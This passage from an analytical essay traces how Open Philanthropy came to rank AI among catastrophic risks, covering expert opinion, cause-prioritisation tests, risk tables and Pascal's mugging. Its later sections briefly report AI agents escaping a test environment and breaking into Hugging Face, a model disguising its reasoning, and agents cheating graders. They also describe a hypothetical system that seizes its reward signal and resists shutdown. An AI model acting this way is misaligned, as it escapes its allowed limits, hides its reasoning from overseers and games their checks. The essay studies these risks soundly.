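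Dietterich saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely, although he did not rule it out. Learning systems ran out of memory. For example, CALO, a military-funded AI assistant, could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. He also saw little economic incentive to build artificial general intelligence, because automating tasks that people already did well had less value. This seems to overlook wages, since an employer can gain a lot from a machine that does a job no better than a person but for much less money.

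Yet Dietterich also doubted that his profession was the right one to ask. The developers of jet propulsion, he said, might not have been the right people to judge whether it would be used to break the land speed record or to build bombers. Similarly, computer scientists in the 1980s had the technology behind the internet but did not anticipate how it would spread in the 1990s. He wanted experts in law, philosophy and economics to join the discussion. By his own account, his doubts about self-improvement deserve more weight than any opinion he has on how governments or companies would use AI.

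### Justified confidence or inaction

In June 2014, Open Philanthropy's staff still disagreed about what to conclude. Alexander Berger, who had conducted all three interviews, wrote in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014) that he was generally inclined to defer to most experts, but had not seen a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that supported their lack of concern. He thought paying for one could be valuable even if it found that the researchers were right.

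In a note added to the same post, Karnofsky asked whether the lack of activity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from a failure to act despite a reasonable possibility that action would help. He guessed the second.

Justified confidence usually comes from work that other people can examine. Few astronomers worry about the largest asteroids, for example, because NASA has tracked nearly all of those big enough to cause a global catastrophe, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries. Astronomers can show these observations to anyone who asks why they are calm. An AI researcher whose confidence is equally justified should be able to say which step in the argument for catastrophe fails and how they know.

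Mitchell and Dietterich could point to steps they doubted, but neither described an investigation that had settled the matter. The AAAI panel had come closest to one. Dietterich, a panel member, called its meeting interesting but said it had produced few concrete results and the questions needed much more investigation. Russell said the panel's main conclusion was that the technology was too far off to matter yet. If that was the panel's real reason for not worrying, its reassurance depended on a forecast about the speed of progress and would no longer hold if progress sped up.

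### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave Karnofsky a better test because it put the argument in front of a large audience. He skimmed the book before it came out in 2014 and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem.

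Friends in the field also told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. This is probably the most informative part of his account. People can't have a considered answer to an argument they have never heard, so their earlier silence had meant little. Karnofsky had thought that AI researchers' unstated counterargument might be his own distinction between tools and agents, but he saw none of them making it.

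Some critics did reply. Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas, published the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* and invited comments of up to 500 words. Open Philanthropy thought the discussion broadly represented the case against worrying, and found it unconvincing. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) argued that some participants had misunderstood the standard argument and probably had not had time to read Bostrom's book. It added that they might have been answering arguments they had heard elsewhere.

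*Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that Russell advised, reports his view that nobody needs to prove that AI will end the world. A convincing argument that the possibility is more than infinitesimal is enough. On Edge, he answered people who saw no conceivable danger for centuries by recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had confidently ruled out extracting atomic energy, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but not how often this happens.

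When critics fail to produce a good reply, we should doubt that they have one. Suppose that a public debate would bring out a good counterargument 70% of the time if experts had one. In our example, experts were silent about 170 theories and had good counterarguments to 90 of them. If all 170 were debated, experts would still have an unstated good counterargument to 27, and they would have none to the other 80 theories left unanswered. So when a debate brings out no good counterargument, the chance that experts have one falls from 53% to 25%.

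That result depends on how thorough the debate is and who judges it. A 500-word comment leaves little room for a technical rebuttal, so 70% may be too high for Edge. Karnofsky also judged the criticisms himself, although he had earlier felt unqualified to do so. Even if the critics had no good answer, Bostrom's argument could still depend on premises that nobody had shown to be true.

### The Puerto Rico conference

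Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when it learned of a conference on the subject. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held it in Puerto Rico in January 2015 for about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and other experts. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) reports that Mitchell, Dietterich and Selman all attended. Its author had expected objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk, and was surprised to find agreement that there were many challenges ahead.

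By the end of the conference, almost everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 A Year in Review*. Thousands of others signed later. Open Philanthropy (2015), which had sent two representatives, called the conference "a major update". It took the letter as fairly clear evidence that a wide range of experts saw real risks and thought that useful research could begin.

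The letter supports a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. Karnofsky acknowledged that it was broad and did not clearly endorse the arguments in *Superintelligence*. Someone could sign the letter to support more reliable software while doubting that AI would ever threaten humanity, so Mitchell and Dietterich's presence does not show that they had changed their minds. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and researchers who thought the subject was silly had less reason to accept.

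Open Philanthropy's staff thought the letter was grounds for concern whatever the signatories had meant. If the signatories wanted research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, they had signed without commenting on a major issue, which suggested that well-placed people were failing to examine it. Since either reading supports concern, the argument is reasonable only if some other response would have been reassuring, such as a public explanation from leading researchers of why people would stay in control. The staff had been looking for such an explanation since 2014 and had not found one.

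### When no field has the experts

By early 2015, Karnofsky believed he had misjudged the experts' silence. He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise". The risks depended on both technical and social questions, did not bear on any obvious near-term problem and did not belong to any particular branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

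He had other reasons for changing his mind. The excitement about reinforcement learning made him think agents might be easier to build than tools. Progress in deep learning, which trains large networks on data, made it seem less likely that people would be able to see how a system reached its answers. MIRI had also become better organised, and he had come to think more highly of the effective altruists who had introduced him to the subject.

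Karnofsky did not think he had been unreasonable before. He had discussed the ideas at length with their defenders, and new evidence had changed his mind, not the discovery of a simple fallacy. He still refused to bet on ideas he had not investigated much, but he decided to investigate unusual ones sooner and to require less proof before concluding that experts were ignoring an argument because it did not interest them. This approach seems right, but an outsider should still usually defer to a field that does study the question, as epidemiologists study how diseases spread.

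### Did he choose congenial advisers?

Once Karnofsky stopped relying on the silence of computer scientists, he could easily have begun to rely too much on his friends. His main technical advisers on when advanced AI might arrive were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, all early in their careers, and not a representative sample of researchers. He valued their advice because they were at the cutting edge of the field and willing to discuss the question in great detail. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had had only a relatively minor effect on his views.

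In 2012 he criticised MIRI for being too selective about whose feedback it took seriously, and a critic could now say the same of him. He acknowledged this danger in 2016, listing among his reservations that an "echo chamber" of advisers and effective altruists might be distorting his thinking.

His staff tried to correct for this by contacting AI researchers they did not know well and looking especially for sceptics. They had requested 35 conversations and held 25 by the time Open Philanthropy published the results in 2016. About three quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the risks but seemed generally supportive of the plan to work on them.

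The conversations may understate how sceptical researchers are. The staff spoke to "a couple" of highly sceptical researchers, and a few prominent people whom they suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. If two of the 25 were highly sceptical, that is 8%. If everyone in the ten conversations that didn't happen was too, the figure would be 12 out of 35, or 34%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much a few refusals could change the result in such a small sample. People may also be polite to a funder that could pay for their research.

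The conversations were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge the sceptics' reasons. The round of conversations is decent evidence that most researchers had no strong objection to the plan. It is little evidence of whether the risk is large, because most of the plan's supporters had not studied the question either.

### The forecasts in December 2026

We can now check some of the experts' predictions, but predictions about what AI can do need a different test from predictions about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

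| Source and year | Prediction or view | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Capability: an intelligence explosion is unlikely | AI speeds up AI research, but there has been no explosion |
| Dietterich, 2014 | Capability: there may be little economic incentive to build general AI | Companies compete to build it |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Capability: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | It has not arrived, and almost ten years remain |
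| AAAI panel, 2009 | Catastrophe: large-scale loss of control is unlikely | There has been none |
| Mitchell, 2014 | Catastrophe: no significant concern for 20 to 40 years | The period ends between 2034 and 2054 |

The doubts about incentives were the first to be proved wrong. By 2016, funders had committed a billion dollars to OpenAI. Dietterich's example of a learning system that filled its disks in a week is a poor guide to today's agents, which can work on long programming tasks. Anyone who expected AI to keep advancing slowly would have been badly prepared for 2026. Karnofsky's forecast has held up better, though a 10% chance is compatible with either outcome.

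The experts did better on misuse. The AAAI panel and Dietterich both took AI-assisted hacking seriously before they knew of any cases, and state-level groups have since carried out partly autonomous attacks. The panel's request for research on verifying complex systems also looks wise now that OpenAI's agents have escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

Neither the break-in nor the absence of a catastrophe settles whether the panel was right to doubt a large-scale loss of control. People were able to stop the agents in the break-in, and AI still falls short of the abilities that most worried Bostrom and Russell. Ng, another member of the panel, once said that working to stop AI from turning evil was like fighting overpopulation on Mars. He thought the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and said he did not know how to work on it productively. His estimate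 of the timing is still untested, but researchers now have real misbehaviour to study.

Mitchell's description of a possible accident has proved surprisingly accurate. He imagined a system that could act online, was hard to understand and had some motive to hide what it was doing. He expected something like this only in the very long run, but parts of it appeared within 12 years. Agents now use websites, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes disguises its written reasoning.

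## Ranking AI against other catastrophic risks

Someone who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe must still decide whether AI deserves money or time more than pandemics, nuclear weapons or asteroids do. That decision depends on how likely each catastrophe is, how bad it would be, what other people are already doing about it and whether more work would help.

### The three tests

Open Philanthropy chooses between causes with three tests, which Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* defines roughly as follows:

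- *Importance* is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply.
- *Neglectedness* is how little attention and money the problem gets from donors, businesses and governments. Older documents measure the opposite and call it "crowdedness".
- *Tractability* is whether a funder's money could contribute to significant progress.

Cancer, for example, causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding, so tuberculosis is more neglected.

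The tests stand in for expected cost-effectiveness where estimating it directly would be too difficult or error-prone, as Oehlsen (2024) explains in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*. A hypothetical example shows how they combine. Suppose one disease kills a million people a year and receives $1 billion, while another kills 100,000 and receives $10 million, and that 10% more funding would cut deaths from either by 1%. An extra $100 million for the first disease would save 10,000 lives at $10,000 each, while an extra $1 million for the second would save 1,000 lives at $1,000 each. Each additional dollar saves ten times as many lives when spent on the second disease, because that disease receives so much less funding.

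In 2014 Berger applied the tests to global catastrophic risks as a class. The risks did well on importance and were mostly not crowded. He thought governments and insurers neglected them because the danger in any one year is small and much of the benefit of reducing them goes to future generations, who cannot hold anyone to account. The risks did badly on tractability, since people have little experience of such disasters and a funder would struggle to know whether it had made a difference. Berger tentatively concluded that their importance and lack of crowding outweighed their poor tractability.

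### Natural and man-made risks

Berger thought man-made risks were more dangerous than natural ones, partly because humanity has survived natural risks for so long. If people had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving for 300,000 years would have been 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. Our species has existed for roughly that long, so the natural risk is probably lower. At a risk of 1% per century, the chance would have been about one in 12 trillion.

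Berger mentioned that only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so its survival may be weaker evidence than it looks. But what scientists know about particular natural dangers also suggests that natural extinction risk is low. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) notes five mass extinctions in about 540 million years, which suggests a chance of around one in a million per century. Open Philanthropy's staff could believe a figure 10 or even 100 times higher or lower.

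Asteroids are the best-measured danger. One large enough that it might cause a global catastrophe strikes about once in 700,000 years, according to a U.S. National Research Council report that Berger cites. By 2014, NASA had tracked 93% of near-Earth objects that large, which left a risk of about one in 100,000 of such an impact in the next century.

Volcanic eruptions big enough to cause major crop failures might happen as often as once in 10,000 years, which is close to a 1% chance per century. They may therefore be a greater danger than asteroids, but people can't prevent them and can barely predict them. Geomagnetic storms can damage power grids, but estimates of how badly varied widely. For the kind of storm expected about once in 200 years, one consultant feared a global blackout lasting years, while under another model about a tenth of Americans were at risk of losing power for two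 weeks to two years.

People have no comparable record with nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, which are only decades old. Such a short record is consistent with a high risk but does not show that there is one. In 2014 Open Philanthropy's staff guessed, with very limited confidence, that new technology was more dangerous than nature. The case for treating AI as a catastrophic risk therefore needs arguments about how AI could cause harm, because its newness proves little.

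### The order in 2014

In June 2014, Berger's leading candidates were biosecurity, geoengineering and AI, in that order. He thought each might carry a 1% or greater risk of extreme harm in the next 50 to 100 years, though the risks were very hard to quantify. Nuclear weapons could do as much damage, but philanthropists already spent tens of millions of dollars a year on the issue. American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions a year on climate change.

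Biosecurity covers natural pandemics, bioterrorism and dangerous research. Flu was a likely threat, and engineered diseases were possibly a greater one. The U.S. government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation working on it. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Berger was interested in research and rules for it because even a small country might be able to afford it and start a conflict by acting alone. His staff found only about $10 million a year of funding worldwide.

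Berger was not confident that AI should rank above some of the causes he had left out, and he expected to give it less money than the other two causes he had chosen. Most AI researchers who worried about risks had accidents and crime in mind. Berger did not consider those global catastrophic risks, but he thought the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents might be one.

Karnofsky found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He agreed there were reasons to doubt that much preparation was worthwhile yet, but thought the stakes justified work even if it was unlikely to have any effect. He wanted well-resourced, full-time efforts with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, and knew of none. The three tests could not settle this disagreement because they include no rule for how large the stakes must be to make up for a small chance of helping. In a later update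 that year, Open Philanthropy named only biosecurity and geoengineering as its top contenders among these risks.

### The 2015 table

In early 2015, after the Puerto Rico conference, GiveWell published a table of the project's priorities. These are the entries for five of the causes, with 1 as the highest priority:

| Cause | Priority | Risk | Openings for a funder | Worst scenario and its likelihood within 100 years |
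|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong | Synthetic pandemic: highly uncertain but quite plausible |
| AI | 2 | High | Highly uncertain | Extremely powerful agent with misaligned values: highly uncertain but plausible |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Few suitable ones left | Nuclear winter after a war between major powers: highly uncertain but somewhat plausible |
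| Climate change (except geoengineering) | 4 | Medium-high | Few suitable ones left | War or other major instability after disastrous climate change: highly uncertain but plausible |
| Asteroids | 5 | Low | Moderate | Impact of an object more than 10 km wide: extremely unlikely |

AI shared second place with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. The storms were only a medium-low risk, but they ranked level with AI because they offered relatively strong opportunities.

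Open Philanthropy considered AI highly important but did not know what would be left to fund, partly because Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to research on the subject. Few people worked on AI risk, so one large donor might have been able to pay for most of the good projects available at the time. Biosecurity had clearer room for more money, even though the U.S. government was spending about 500 times Musk's commitment on it in a single year. The field had many known gaps, and a philanthropist might also influence how the government spent its billions.

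The priorities also depended on staffing. Open Philanthropy wanted a full-time specialist for biosecurity, a complicated field with many possible grants, but thought it could follow AI without one. Its staff saw biosecurity as the most threatening risk on the list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", so AI's second place did not mean they thought it was clearly less dangerous.

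Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made AI a major priority in 2016. By July 2025, AI and biosecurity were the only specific catastrophic risks with their own programmes there, though it also had programmes for forecasting and for building up the field. It now gives more weight to importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less to tractability, which it has found hard to judge in advance. It will also work in a crowded field if the problem is important enough. These changes favour AI, because the weak point in the case for it in 2015 was doubt about what a funder could usefully do, but they also make it easier to spend a lot on a large problem that money cannot solve.

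Governments do not always publish a ranking. The American law on catastrophic risk, for instance, covers emerging technologies without giving AI a place among them. Budgets can be more revealing. The Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years for measures against biological catastrophes, while the National Science Foundation offered $20 million in grants for AI safety research, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

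### Comparing expected deaths

The table gives the expected deaths per year from several risks, assuming every catastrophe kills two billion people. That figure is invented, and a real catastrophe could kill far fewer or far more.

| Risk | Chance per century | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, before tracking | 1 in 7,000 | 2,900 |
| Asteroids, with 93% tracked | 1 in 100,000 | 200 |
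| Another risk, at 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Another risk, at 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Another risk, at 1% | 1 in 100 | 200,000 |
| Another risk, at 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 million |

AI is a greater danger than untracked asteroids if its chance of causing such a catastrophe exceeds about one in 7,000 per century. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI, 0.38% by 2100, is about 27 times that threshold. Someone can therefore be quite sceptical about AI risk and still rank it well above asteroids.

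AI is harder to rank above everyday causes of death. Lead poisoning kills more than 1.5 million people a year, according to Coefficient Giving. To match that in expected deaths, a catastrophe that killed two billion people would need a 7.5% probability per century, and one that killed all 8.3 billion would need about 1.8%.

A smaller risk can be the better one to work on. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013*, Shulman, then a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, said the effort to get governments to spend on asteroids had been highly successful. Astronomers already knew what to do and only needed more money, and a bad asteroid policy would not make an impact more likely. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, governments already spend billions and some policies could backfire.

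### Counting future people

The ranking also depends on whether human extinction would be much worse than a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. In the 2008 survey at Oxford, the median participant gave an engineered pandemic a 10% chance of killing at least a billion people before 2100 but only a 2% chance of causing extinction. The median for AI was 5% for both outcomes, so AI ranked below the pandemic as a risk of a billion deaths and above it as a risk of extinction.

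Shulman attributed this difference to the chance of recovery. Survivors of a nuclear war would probably recover, because effects such as nuclear winter fade with time. A dangerous AI would probably grow more capable, so a catastrophe it caused would be more likely to become permanent.

This example shows how much weight future people need to change the ranking. Suppose nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing two billion people this century and a 0.1% chance of ending humanity's future, and AI has a 0.4% chance of killing everyone, close to the superforecasters' figure.

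- Counting only people alive today, nuclear war causes a million expected deaths a year and AI about 330,000, so nuclear war ranks first.
- AI is four times as likely to end humanity's future. It therefore ranks first if losing all future generations is as bad as losing more than about 22 billion present lives, which is less than three times the world's population.

If the chance of extinction from AI were 3%, as the experts in the same tournament estimated, AI would rank first even without counting future people.

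Almost any effort to prevent a catastrophe can look cheap to a funder who gives enormous weight to future people. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill estimate that early efforts to detect asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents per life. Thorstad argues in Reflective altruism's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated by many orders of magnitude.

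Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose every century carries a one in six risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect to survive about five more centuries. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that to only six, because the later risks would remain.

The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. Shulman thought the risk might fall as violence declined, people settled in space and humanity ran out of dangerous new technologies to discover. People who prioritize AI for the sake of a vast future therefore have to believe that the risk is high now and will become very low later.

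### Other rankings

Two well-known lists cover many risks at once. In *Global Challenges*, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) assessed 12 risks for the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm. They gave most risks two probabilities, one for crossing a threshold beyond which civilisation might collapse and one for an "infinite impact", which means extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave his own estimates of existential risk over the next 100 years.

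| Risk | Threshold (2015 list) | Infinite impact (2015 list) | Existential catastrophe (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 5% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The 2015 figures cover the next 100 years, except those for climate change, which cover 200. Pamlin and Armstrong considered AI the least understood of the risks. The only estimates they found came from a small group of people, many of them passionate about AI. They used the same range in both columns because most experts assumed that an AI powerful enough to cross the threshold could also cause an infinite impact. AI ranks first at the top of that range and last at the bottom, so the list hardly ranks it. They called their numbers "placeholder estimates" and planned to improve them.

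Ord estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. He gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2120 and a 20% chance of then causing such a catastrophe, and multiplied the two. He put the risk from all sources at one in six, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

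*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* found even that margin surprisingly narrow. It also said it was unclear whether Ord's figure for "unaligned" AI included misuse or a gradual handover of power. If the figure did not include them, the total risk from AI would be higher than 10% on Ord's view.

The 2015 list gives good reason to doubt the margin between AI and the other risks. Ord's estimates are 10 times as high as Pamlin and Armstrong's for climate change, 20 times for nuclear war, 100 times for natural pandemics and 300 times for engineered ones, although both describe much the same outcome. The lists are also not independent. Armstrong worked at the same institute as Ord, and Ord is named among the contributors to the 2015 list. Their agreement that AI could be the greatest risk is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

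### Comparing measurements with guesses

These rankings place measured risks next to guesses, which tends to push the guesses to the top. Imagine ten dangers that each have a true probability of 0.1%. Researchers have measured five of them correctly. For each of the other five, their guess is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 97% chance that at least one guess is too high, which would put a danger at the top of the list with a probability of 1%. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it happens even if the researchers have no bias towards alarming answers.

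Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Governments have to set priorities, and they don't worry much about an alien invasion even though nobody can rule one out. An estimate of 10% existential risk from AI over a few decades would make it a top priority, but they think such forecasts are far too unreliable to be useful for policy.

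The objection is strong against a precise ranking. But asteroid risk is unusually well measured, and estimates of most other catastrophic risks also depend on guesswork. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of nuclear war at around 3% per century and Ord puts it at about 5%, while forecasters on Metaculus gave it an 11% chance before 2070. Researchers also disagree about whether smoke from burning cities would cause a famine that killed billions. Metaculus forecasts imply a 7.6% chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen will kill at least a tenth of the world's people within five years.

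We can test the ranking by reducing the most speculative estimates the most and seeing whether the order changes. If we divide Ord's figure for AI by 100, it equals his figure for nuclear war and is still about seven times the chance of an asteroid catastrophe before tracking began. AI's place above asteroids therefore seems fairly secure, but its place above nuclear war and pandemics does not.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

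Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify much more spending on catastrophic risks without giving future generations any special weight. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within a decade, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

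They then apply the method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution:

1. A package of measures against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over a decade.
2. It would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
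4. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit might come only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today, which is still more than the cost.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think this matters politically, because an argument based on the whole human future would also justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject.

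The second step is a judgement, and it is the weakest of the steps. The package would fail the test if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

Of the roughly $320 billion in listed costs, about $299 billion is for biological threats and only up to $10 billion is for AI. The pandemic measures could make the whole package worthwhile even if the AI spending achieved nothing. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year.

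Using the same values, spending $10 billion to reduce AI risk would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe within the decade by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. The money would have to remove about 0.15% of the decade's AI risk if that risk is 10% per century, or about 4% if it is 0.4% per century. A government can ask whether research could achieve that without first deciding whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war.

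## Deciding whether to act early, and what attention costs

Even when a risk is serious, spending money on it this year can be a poor choice, because people who start later might do the work better. Funders who start early can also do damage, for example by provoking bad laws or helping a company build the dangerous technology sooner.

### Waiting or starting

The best argument for waiting in 2015 was that the largest risks were probably still decades away, and that people who could see what advanced AI looked like would understand its dangers much better. An engineer asked in 1890 to make air travel safe would have had little to work with for the same reason. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its shallow investigation that these later researchers might do the most important work regardless of what anyone did in 2015, making early efforts redundant or inefficient.

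Its staff still saw good reasons to start. The technology might come sooner than expected, since many researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions within ten years. Building a research field also takes years. And some of the work would help with nearer problems, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, even if it never affected the long run.

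Suppose a field needs 15 years to mature. If advanced AI is 40 years away, a funder can wait 25 years and lose nothing. If it is 20 years away, the funder can wait five, and if it is ten years away, the funder is already late. A funder who does not know when advanced AI will arrive has to compare the consequences of starting too early with those of starting too late, and in 2015 starting early cost little.

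The field was tiny. MIRI took in about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million. Musk's $10 million would have paid for both for more than four years. About 300 researchers applied to the Future of Life Institute for that money, asking for nearly $100 million in total. Many researchers were therefore willing to do this work if someone funded it, although their applications were not evidence that the work would reduce the risk.

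There were also concrete problems to work on. Amodei and Steinhardt suggested research on getting AI systems to learn people's values, recognise when their predictions might be badly wrong, and keep working when circumstances change.

Open Philanthropy's staff thought it was too early to campaign for regulation, because people understood neither the risks nor the policy options well. They worried that funding the field might encourage premature rules, but guessed that it would discourage them. They thought careful study would make unnecessary rules less likely, and that the public might see less need for regulation if computer scientists were visibly working on the problem themselves.

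### The 2016 decision

Karnofsky had long thought that AI risk was important and neglected, but he doubted that anyone could do much about it yet. He had expected transformative AI to use methods so different from existing ones that early technical work would be useless. When Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016, he explained that he gave this argument less weight once he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Conversations with researchers had also convinced him that some technical problems were worth studying however long transformative AI took to arrive.

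One of his examples was a system that learns by maximising a reward signal, as a game-playing program maximises its score. A more capable system might take control of the signal, set it permanently to the maximum and try to avoid being switched off. It could look safe in testing because it had not yet learned enough to do this. Developers now face a milder version of the problem in agents that cheat to satisfy their graders. So researchers in 2016 could identify a problem that still mattered ten years later, though judging by how often today's agents cheat, nobody seems to have solved it.

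Open Philanthropy committed mainly the time of its senior staff, which was scarcer than its money, and planned to review the decision after about a year. Few grants were ready to make. Besides the danger of an echo chamber, Karnofsky listed these reservations:

- He held the 10% estimate with only "moderate robustness". The figure he could defend with high robustness was 1%.
- AI companies and academics might do all the useful work without a philanthropist's help.
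- It might be futile to plan for distant and poorly understood risks.
- Catastrophic accidents might turn out to be fairly easy to prevent.
- Publicity might lead to exaggerated news stories and then to harmful regulation.

He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions. He made AI a priority because so much was at stake and so few people were working on it.

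The companies have since taken up safety research, but outsiders still have useful work to do. For example, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that the funder supports, helped conduct an independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI would have had trouble persuading the public that its own account was impartial.

### A worked estimate

A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether the work helps. These inputs are only illustrative, although the first matches Karnofsky's estimate:

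- There is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within the period.
- If it arrives, there is a 5% chance that it kills everyone.
- A research programme removes 1% of that risk.

Multiplying the three gives a 1 in 20,000 chance that the programme prevents the catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, the programme saves 400,000 lives in expectation. If it costs $1 billion, that is $2,500 per life, not counting future generations.

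If the funder could instead save lives for $5,000 each by fighting disease, the research programme would still save twice as many lives per dollar. But if the programme removes only 0.1% of the risk, it costs $25,000 per life, five times as much as fighting disease. The decision depends on whether the programme removes more or less than 0.5% of the risk, and the funder can't learn that from surveys of researchers or tests of AI systems.

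### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky had already described the problem with arguing that the stakes are so high that the last input hardly matters. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. However unlikely you think the threat is, he can name a number large enough for the expected value to favour paying. Yudkowsky did not want to accept that conclusion, but could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with it.

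Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that an estimate is only one piece of evidence, and that people should combine it with what they already know about how much good actions usually do. For example, a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better bet than one with three reviews averaging five.

Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose the values of possible actions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone estimates that an action is worth X, and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of s, the adjusted value is X / (1 + s²).

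| Estimate | Typical error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

A fairly precise estimate keeps half its value, while a very imprecise one loses nearly all of it. If the error grows with the size of the claim, a bigger threat from the mugger gives us less reason to pay him.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky used this reasoning to reject the argument that MIRI deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny. He suggested that donors determined to reduce existential risk could put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations.

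*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* replied that Karnofsky's method might count the same doubts twice. An estimator may already have lowered a figure because such projects usually fail, and a reader who adjusts it again for that reason will lower it too far. The bell curve also makes actions that do vastly more good than average almost impossible, so someone who thinks such actions are merely rare should discount less. Karnofsky accepted that his argument did not rule out charities working on existential risk. He meant it to rule out those with no good case for their own effectiveness.

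The 2016 decision relied on a 10% chance of transformative AI, which is not tiny. But Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, points out that even when a catastrophe is likely, the chance of preventing it may be tiny. If God were going to toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, the chance of hell would be 50%. If a stranger then offered to fix the toss in return for your wallet, the chance that handing it over would make any difference would be negligible. Thornley thinks that people's chance of making a difference to AI risk is high enough to be worth acting on.

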